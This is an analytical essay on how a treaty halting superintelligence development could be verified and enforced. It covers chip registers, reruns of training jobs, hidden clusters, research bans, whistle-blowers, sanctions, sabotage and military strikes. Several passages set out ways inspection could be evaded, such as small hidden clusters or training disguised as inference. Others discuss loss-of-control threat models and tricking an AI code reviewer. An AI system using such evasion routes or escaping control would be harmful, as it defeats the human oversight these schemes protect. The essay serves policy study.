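The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, because they must repeatedly combine their updates to the model's weights. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, which would let a company answer customers' questions but not train a large model efficiently. Baker and colleagues think that patterns in power use may also reveal which is happening.

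These signals may become less reliable, because much of the computing in the later rounds of training is inference. A data centre could spend most of its time on work that looks like running a chatbot while its owner used the results to train a better model.

Inspectors can check more directly by repeating some of the work. The operator declares each job, keeps the code and data, and saves copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, reruns that part of the job on a trusted machine and checks that the weights match, apart from small rounding differences. If one declared job in a hundred were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector also has to add up the computing used by the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done, because the operator could otherwise leave a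 forbidden job off the list.

Reruns are intrusive because the inspector needs the operator's code, data and model weights. Recent chips offer a partial solution called confidential computing, in which both sides approve a program that runs on their private data and reveals only the result. The UN board says this can already support some checks but is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. Rerunning a rival's workloads across a whole country is still only a proposal.

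### One data centre under the treaty

A hypothetical data centre in northern China has 20,000 H100-equivalents and runs existing chatbots for paying customers. Because it has more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors arrive on the treaty's first day to prevent anyone from taking chips away. The company keeps the building and the chips. Within 120 days the Chinese government enters the chips in the register, and the company must then give 14 days' notice and get approval before it moves any chips. Technicians install cameras and meters, the company declares its computing jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them.

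In the second year, the meters record two days of heavy traffic between the chips, although the company has declared only chatbot work. The company says its engineers were testing the network. The United States is not satisfied and raises a formal concern. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain the traffic.

That is too slow for a data centre of this size. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, all 20,000 together would reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. The company could finish a forbidden run before China had to acknowledge the complaint.

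The treaty does have a faster remedy. If its technical body decides that it cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off. But the United States and China each have a veto over the body's decisions, so Beijing could presumably keep them running. If the United States suspected a second, undeclared site nearby, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. This would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China and which decides by consensus. China could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory. (The Chemical Weapons Convention does the reverse, and lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.)

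This is the weakest part of the scheme, though the drafters may be right that neither power would accept less control. The scheme partly compensates by having each country run its own verification effort, with full access to the technical body's data. If China used its veto, the United States would know, and would still see the meter readings.

### How much could go missing

If the world had 10 million H100-equivalent AI chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, 100,000 would be missing. Together they could do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the American pause would begin, in about three days.

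The real stock is probably about three times as large. Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The Russian trade site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates that growth to the year ending in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 figure by 2.6 gives a stock of about 31 million by mid-2026. One per cent of that, 310,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 22 hours and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ in about three months.

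A government would find it hard to hide all 310,000 missing chips in one place. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. An actual H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, which gives 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At those rates, the missing chips would need between 350 and 430 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes. The owner might pass the site off as a smelter until somebody visited, but a warehouse wouldn't use that much power.

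But the missing chips could be in many places. The next table shows what hidden clusters of different sizes could do, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view.

| Hidden chips | Share of 31 million | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310,000 | 1% | 434 MW | 2 hours | 22 hours | hard to hide |
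| 100,000 | 0.3% | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14 MW | 3 days | 29 days | probably |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | unclear |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.14 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would be hard to detect because it uses no more power than a modest factory, yet it could exceed the treaty's cap within a month. If inspectors accounted for 99.99 per cent of the world's chips, they would still be missing 3,100, enough for three such clusters. No method of counting is likely to be that exact, so the treaty would depend on informers and intelligence agencies to find the missing chips.

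Such a breach would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters deliberately set their cap low. A higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to verify, since 1,000 chips would need about 79 years to reach it, but it would also permit far more powerful models.

### Chips that have already left the factory

Critics can reasonably say that it is too late to track chips from the factory when millions have already left it. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring new production is not enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They propose tracing older chips through sales records, inspections and rewards for owners who hand them in. This should work for the big cloud companies, but less well for servers that have been resold.

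This answer gets weaker the longer monitoring is delayed. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On the estimates above, the first half of 2026 alone added about 11 million H100-equivalents that no treaty body had tracked. AI chips last several years, so even if factory monitoring began tomorrow, the untracked chips would not wear out until well into the next decade.

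Smuggling makes old chips harder to trace because the sales records name the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for the estimate. Court cases confirm smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

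These chips might not stay hidden under a treaty. Their owners hid them from American customs officers, but Chinese officials may know where many of them are. If China wanted the treaty to work, it could declare them, particularly if the United States promised not to punish the buyers. They would also be the obvious chips to leave out of a declaration if China wanted to cheat.

The uncertainty about China's total is larger still. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He is confident only that this is right within a factor of ten. His colleague Nick Corvino reached the same figure in *A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. The agreement is weaker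 evidence than it looks, because Corvino's total depends on how much of China's computing he assumes is in use. He estimated that the services need 558,000 chips, then multiplied by five on the assumption that a fifth of the total is working at any moment. His own range for that share is 10 to 30 per cent, which would give a total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

A treaty would narrow this range because inspectors could check Chinese purchase records, and chips Chinese companies rent abroad would appear in other countries' registers. Without access to China, nobody could tell whether a declaration that differed from the estimates by a million chips was false.

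### China's own chips

China also makes AI chips that don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. That is only about 3 per cent of the total for the companies listed, but it would be enough for 132 of the awkward 1,000-chip clusters every quarter.

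Inspectors would therefore need to be in the Chinese factories from the start. The draft treaty would give them that access and halt production at any plant without monitoring in place. A secret production line would be hard to build because advanced chips require highly specialised plants and equipment. But this reassurance would weaken if China replaced the foreign machines and memory that its factories still need. There would then be more Chinese plants to inspect and fewer foreign suppliers whose records inspectors could use to detect a false count.

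### Training across many small sites

A developer might try to avoid detection by spreading one training run over many small sites. Today's methods work best when the chips are close together and have very fast connections, so splitting them up makes training slower and less efficient. The treaty draft counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if they work on a job together, even when each group is below the limit of 16. Inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were connected, which satellites could not show.

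The reply depends on the methods staying inefficient. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if thousands of ordinary consumer devices could train a powerful model together, checks on AI chips would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues would forbid research into such methods. There is good reason to act before the methods improve, but inspecting chips would then rely on a ban on research.

### Military and commercial secrets

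Inspection would also expose secrets that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Under the treaty draft, a company planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. The technical body would then have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. A small American company training a medical model could reasonably object to giving Chinese officials its main commercial advantage.

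The draft offers some protection by requiring supervised access and barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices away. For the most sensitive work, the UN board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. But an expert can remember a good idea without copying a file, so supervision protects a company's data better than its methods.

Military sites are harder to check. Armies and intelligence agencies have computers above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and use many of them for work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues would allow these sites to have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but admit that other countries might think this unfair. Those countries might also think it dangerous, because a military base is where a government would put a forbidden project.

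Perhaps the least revealing approach is to physically limit the speed of the connections between chips. An inspector could confirm that the cables were too slow for large-scale training without learning what the computers were calculating. This might suit an intelligence agency that only wanted to run existing models, but it would not suit a weapons laboratory, whose simulations also need fast connections.

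## Checking limits on AI research

Limits on chips work only as long as training a dangerous model takes many chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as the treaty's drafters assume, a month-long run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 37 chips three years from now. Inspectors might find a cluster of 1,000 chips but would probably miss one of 37. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware.

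Some research would also make inspection harder, such as work on training one model across many small sites. More efficient chips would do the same work with less electricity, which would make a site easier to hide. The drafters think much better training methods exist, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

### What the treaty would forbid

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

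- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs;
- methods for spreading training over many sites or getting around the compute caps;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on a single application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

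A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into a prohibited category and a controlled one, which scientists could pursue under monitoring. If a new method looked dangerous, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately move the boundary between the categories, which could prohibit a project that had been lawful. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

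The division would often have to judge a method before anyone knew what it could do. The transformer, for example, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation. Officials applying the treaty's rules at the time could easily have classed it as work on a single application and allowed it.

### How visible research is

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how inspectors could check compliance with limits on AI research. He assumes a treaty is in place but leaves open exactly which research it should cover. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

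Researchers need chips to test most ideas, but often only a few. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 improvements that Barnett studied, and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in three and a half hours. His figures leave out failed experiments that nobody published, but even if those took a hundred times as much compute, the work would take eight H100s only about two weeks.

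Testing an idea at scale is easier to detect. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the most capable models eventually needs more chips. Barnett found that the median compute used to develop an improvement, excluding those that needed almost none, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's cap, by 2028. But he warns that researchers short of chips would look for ideas that take less compute to test.

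The number of researchers is more encouraging for inspectors. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter. He also expects a criminal ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take at least ten years instead of one. Progress would probably slow by less, because the people who carried on could try the most promising ideas first.

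### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways of checking or supporting a research ban, in four groups. Within each group he puts the most promising first.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | whistle-blowers; spying on known high-risk targets; searching for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
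| Declared organisations (12) | code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records open to inspectors; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | review of training methods; monitoring of what models read and write; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
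| Spread of dangerous resources (3) | preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |

Five of these don't detect anything: the orders from leaders, the education and the three measures in the last row. Scher includes them because they would still give other countries some reassurance.

Scher would rely first on whistle-blowers to expose secret projects. The treaty would void any contract that stopped them from speaking, and would offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty's drafters are more hesitant about money, because a government might think its citizens were being paid to defect.

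The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments suspected this but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Informers might also expose secret AI research, but a ban on superintelligence would require violations to be detected sooner.

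For declared companies, Scher prefers automated code review. An AI would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about suspected violations. This would protect trade secrets better than having a foreign auditor read everything. But the company would have to prove it had submitted all its code, and inspectors would have to be sure nobody could trick the reviewing AI.

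Inspectors could also review the training code at large data centres, which they would already be monitoring, for undeclared methods. This could catch a team that developed a forbidden method on a few hidden chips and then wanted a large data centre to train a model with it. The review can't prevent the discovery or its use in a secret data centre, but it would make the discovery much less valuable to anyone without a secret data centre.

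Scher acknowledges that some options are weak. Signed statements are easy to collect but would not stop a skilled cheat, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Software that limits chips to approved models resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Testing models for unexplained gains could justify an investigation but not prove a violation. Whistle-blowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin quickly, whereas most checks on chip use need years of development.

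Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The most intrusive mechanisms are probably the monitoring software and the secure workplaces, where researchers could not bring their own phones. He works for an institute that wants a ban, so his uncertainty about how easily countries could verify one is significant.

### A team of twenty

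Suppose twenty employees of a declared AI company secretly test a new training method in a rented office. They have eight H100s, half the number the treaty allows without monitoring. The chips draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car, and finish an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP in under four days.

The checks on declared chips would not detect the project, because nobody has to declare a cluster this small. The measures against the spread of algorithms and models would not help much, since the team already knows the methods it used before. The company's code review would miss the project unless someone used a work computer for it. An auditor might notice that twenty people were often tired or absent, and some of the twenty might have to sign a false statement that they were doing no restricted research.

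The best chance of detecting a secret research project is that a member reports it. If each member of a team of 20 independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64 per cent. For a team of three, it would be only 14 per cent. The chances would be lower for real teams, because they would choose members they trusted.

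Suppose nobody talks, and after a year the team wants to test its method at 10²³ FLOP. The test would take another year on the eight chips, but only three days on 1,000 rented ones. A run of that size needs approval under the treaty, so inspectors would read the code and find an unfamiliar method. The team could avoid this only with a hidden cluster, which is much easier to get if its government is helping.

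The same checks would also raise suspicions about innocent people. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from readings such as a chip's power use and temperature. In ordinary tests it was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of jobs that were not training. If a group of data centres ran 10,000 non-training jobs and ten hidden training runs, the program would catch all or nearly all of the hidden runs but also raise about 306 false alarms, so about 97 per cent of its alarms would be false.

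The alarm would also flag legal training, because it cannot distinguish old methods from new ones. Inspectors could use it only as a reason to look at the code. But there would be mistakes in code review too, and nobody knows how many. If 5,000 researchers each submitted ten changes a week and the reviewing AI wrongly flagged one change in a thousand, inspectors would have 50 innocent cases to investigate every week.

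Some of these cases would be hard to settle even if inspectors had full access. Twenty engineers trying to find tumours in hospital scans might invent a training method that needs half as much data. The treaty encourages their purpose, but the method might work just as well for a general-purpose model. An inspector would have to decide whether the engineers had broken the rules by inventing it.

### Freedom to publish

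American law would be a serious obstacle to a research ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would be blocking speech before publication. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which would be difficult for a paper that merely made training 20 per cent cheaper.

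Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech, although the case never produced a binding precedent. Drawing on this case, Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which only a machine can use. A government could therefore restrict the release of a model more easily than publication of the method used to train it, even though the method might do more to undermine a compute cap.

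Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent for a ban on publication. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

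Voluntary secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States began to withhold their results, including a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But much of the underlying physics was already public, and Soviet spies later obtained the bomb's design. Governments also did not have to rely on secrecy alone, because they could control uranium and plutonium.

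Biologists have restricted their own work too. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, but it dropped its objection within months and the journals published both papers. The United States has had more success controlling the pathogens themselves. Laboratories must register to keep the most dangerous ones, and the FBI vets the people who handle them.

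These examples suggest that a government would do better to forbid unlicensed experiments than to censor papers. A scientist could then describe a new method but would need permission to test it. Such a rule should be easier to defend in court, though it would not stop someone in a country outside the treaty from reading the paper and running the experiment.

### Watching scientists

The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and would track where those researchers worked. A scientist in California with relatives in China could reasonably fear such an interview, even with an American official in the room. People who need a security clearance accept this kind of scrutiny when they take the job, but most AI researchers never agreed to it.

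Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that governments already surveil people extensively, and that narrow powers and public reporting could limit abuse. The first point is a reason to want a ban if their forecast is right, but it doesn't show that any particular method of surveillance is necessary. The existence of extensive surveillance is also a weak reason to accept more.

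Governments could rely more on incentives. In 1994 the United States, Russia and other partners opened a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion, far less than the cost of one of the largest data centres. The payments would not stop a committed violator, but they would reduce the number of people governments need to watch.

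### Safety research and private ideas

A research ban could also delay the safety work that is supposed to make the ban unnecessary. Methods for controlling models often make them more useful. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. The treaty could put such work in its controlled category, but scientists would then need approval for many experiments, and cautious officials might refuse the most informative ones.

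Safety research might even help a pause last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to stop advancing. As the supply of compute grows, a secret project can reach the level where they stopped more quickly, which leaves less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds through month 18.9, or through month 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research and can verify it. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the result is a good argument against banning safety research along with other AI research.

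Inspectors cannot stop someone from thinking of a better algorithm at home. Nine of Barnett's 36 improvements needed almost no training runs because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. But even these needed a lot of hardware for short tests, and most other ideas have to be tried before anyone knows whether they work. A theorist working alone would therefore be a limited threat under today's methods. The threat would grow if a completely different approach to AI needed very little computing.

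### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need far fewer experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistle-blowers.

It would need more computing, but not necessarily enough to be detected. A thousand copies of a model with 100 billion weights, each producing 100 tokens a second, would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. About 20 H100s could supply that in theory, though in practice it might take 50 to 100. Either number is over the treaty's limit of 16, but even a cluster of 100 is difficult to find.

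How easily inspectors could detect the project depends heavily on how many experiments these AI researchers would have to run. A hundred chips might be enough if they could get far by reasoning and running small tests, but if they needed large training runs, the project would require a much bigger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to detect. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much frontier research depends on compute.

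AI systems doing research on declared chips would be easier to monitor than human researchers, because they leave a written record of everything they read and write. Scher suggests using software to scan the whole record for forbidden research, and expects this to raise fewer legal objections than surveillance of scientists. But the same chips would also serve ordinary customers, so the software would have to scan their medical questions and private letters too. Companies already scan conversations for some kinds of misuse, but proving to a rival country that they had scanned everything would be much harder.

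The treaty avoids most of this by assuming that existing models are safe to run. Its drafters wrote in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. METR found in November 2026 that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's progress, so that assumption looks out of date, although people still direct the work.

Governments could try to stop developers from building models that are good at AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. Such a rule would make future models worse at ordinary programming, and a low score would not prove that a model lacked the skill. The rule would also not affect models that people have already downloaded. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), once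 catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run them.

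## What happens when a country refuses or cheats

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run can report it but not stop it. If the country responsible never signed the agreement, or has decided to break it, other governments will have to persuade or force it to stop. How hard that would be depends on how much the country wants superintelligence and what its leaders expect to happen once they have it.

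### Why a country might race

Critics of a ban often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a mathematical model of two states. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

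In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, so it advances more slowly but never loses control of what it builds. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both sides. The authors estimated that figure from surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control is worth −C. If C is 1, leaders think going from defeat to loss of control is as bad as going from victory to defeat.

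The next table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states. It assumes enough uncertainty about the technology that a state wins 68 per cent of the time if it races while the other pauses.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if C = 0.5 | Payoff if C = 1.5 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| races | pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| pauses | races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
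| races | races | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

When C is 0.5, the critics are right. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 0.35 each instead of 0.50. When C is 1.5, each country does best by copying the other. Both would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone, so they need a way to trust each other. When C is 3, pausing is better even if the rival races. The shifts between these three cases happen when C is about 0.76 and 2.17.

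A gap between the countries makes restraint harder for the one behind. Suppose the leader would win an equal race 73 per cent of the time and C is 1.5. The leader should then pause and the follower should race, whatever the other does. American critics fear that China would race even if the United States paused. Restraint becomes easier if defeat is less than total. If the loser of an even race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two changes come at about 0.23 and 1.22.

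The model leaves out a good deal, and the authors expect that adding more countries would make a pause less stable. In the model, a pause also ends with somebody safely building a superintelligence, a reward that a ban without an end date doesn't promise. The authors argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

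### What leaders believe about control

Supporters of racing think a superintelligence would obey whoever built it. They think it would be the most powerful weapon in history, and that the first country to have it could stay ahead of all others for good. They would rather that country were a democracy than a dictatorship. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Supporters can admit that accidents are possible and still think a careful American project is safer than a careless Chinese one.

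Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think nobody could control a superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They accept that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But they think the true odds are much worse, and that leaders who understood this would sign a treaty to save their own lives and their children's.

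Neither side can prove its case, because the evidence comes from much weaker systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. They say that losing control of a system able to defeat every army on earth would be the worst possible accident, and that a system so far ahead of its rivals probably improved too quickly for safety methods to keep up. This is a good argument that the accident would be serious, but it doesn't settle how likely it is.

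A leader who expects superintelligence to cause disaster still gains little by stopping alone if a rival country will build it anyway. A ban therefore requires leaders in both countries to fear that disaster and to know that the other side fears it too.

### Cutting off chips

The mildest response is to stop supplying the country with chips. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed out.

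The threat to withhold chips is credible even against a nuclear power, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries, and it exempts American-based companies. A mistaken restriction is also fairly easy to reverse, since the exporter can resume shipments.

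Retaliation is likely, though. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Long restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chip industry.

An embargo doesn't remove the chips that a country already has. ChinaTalk published an uncertain estimate that China owns 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that is right and China could run them all together, they would reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. In practice the chips are spread over many sites, so a run would take much longer. An embargo would also be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, although the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea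 could in principle withhold chipmaking machines, processors and memory.

### Sanctions

Governments could also freeze assets, ban travel and restrict trade. The treaty's Executive Council could call for sanctions after finding a violation, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council. Sanctions against either country would therefore have to come from individual governments, many of which depend on trade with it.

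Sanctions are a believable threat, but they work slowly. The Security Council imposed several rounds on Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building nuclear bombs. Years of pressure may be acceptable when the target is enriching uranium, but a large training run takes months at most. Sanctions are more useful for punishing a government that refuses inspectors, since it may need a long time to build a secret project. If the accusation turns out to be false, ordinary people will already have faced higher prices or lost their jobs.

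### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centre if all else failed. The three think states can already do much of this without a treaty. They suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

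A covert cyberattack is the most credible of these threats against a nuclear power, because governments routinely hack each other and can deny it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether such an attack would work, and cite critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, has argued that the scheme needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

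The best precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more. An AI developer could recover faster, because it saves copies of the weights during training and can restart from the last one. An attacker would do more damage by corrupting the training in ways that nobody noticed for months, but that requires deep access to the developer's systems.

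Sabotage could also cause a crisis by mistake. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, most of them caused by hardware faults. A government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for failures like these and retaliate. An attack on a power station could also cut off power to a hospital. Deterrence is also difficult because nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance, which makes it hard for a state to avoid provoking its rival. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles.

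### Attacks on data centres

Yudkowsky and Soares accept military force as a last resort, and the treaty draft permits it. Under the draft, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could seize chips or destroy data centres. It would have to publish its reasons, use no more force than necessary and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

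These safeguards matter, but the draft weakens them by presuming that any unauthorised AI development over its limits aims at superintelligence. Because those limits are low, a company that secretly trained a fairly ordinary chatbot could give a foreign government part of its legal case for bombing. The force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the government ordering the attack would judge that first. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so it would not cover a country that had refused to join.

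Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran as precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the strikes on Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered bombing China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

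But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Nuclear powers have also survived limited attacks on each other. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases and stopped after four days. Katzke and Futerman worry that a country falling behind might expect a small attack to stay small. They mention a war game in which the countries behind in the race regularly ended up in military conflict.

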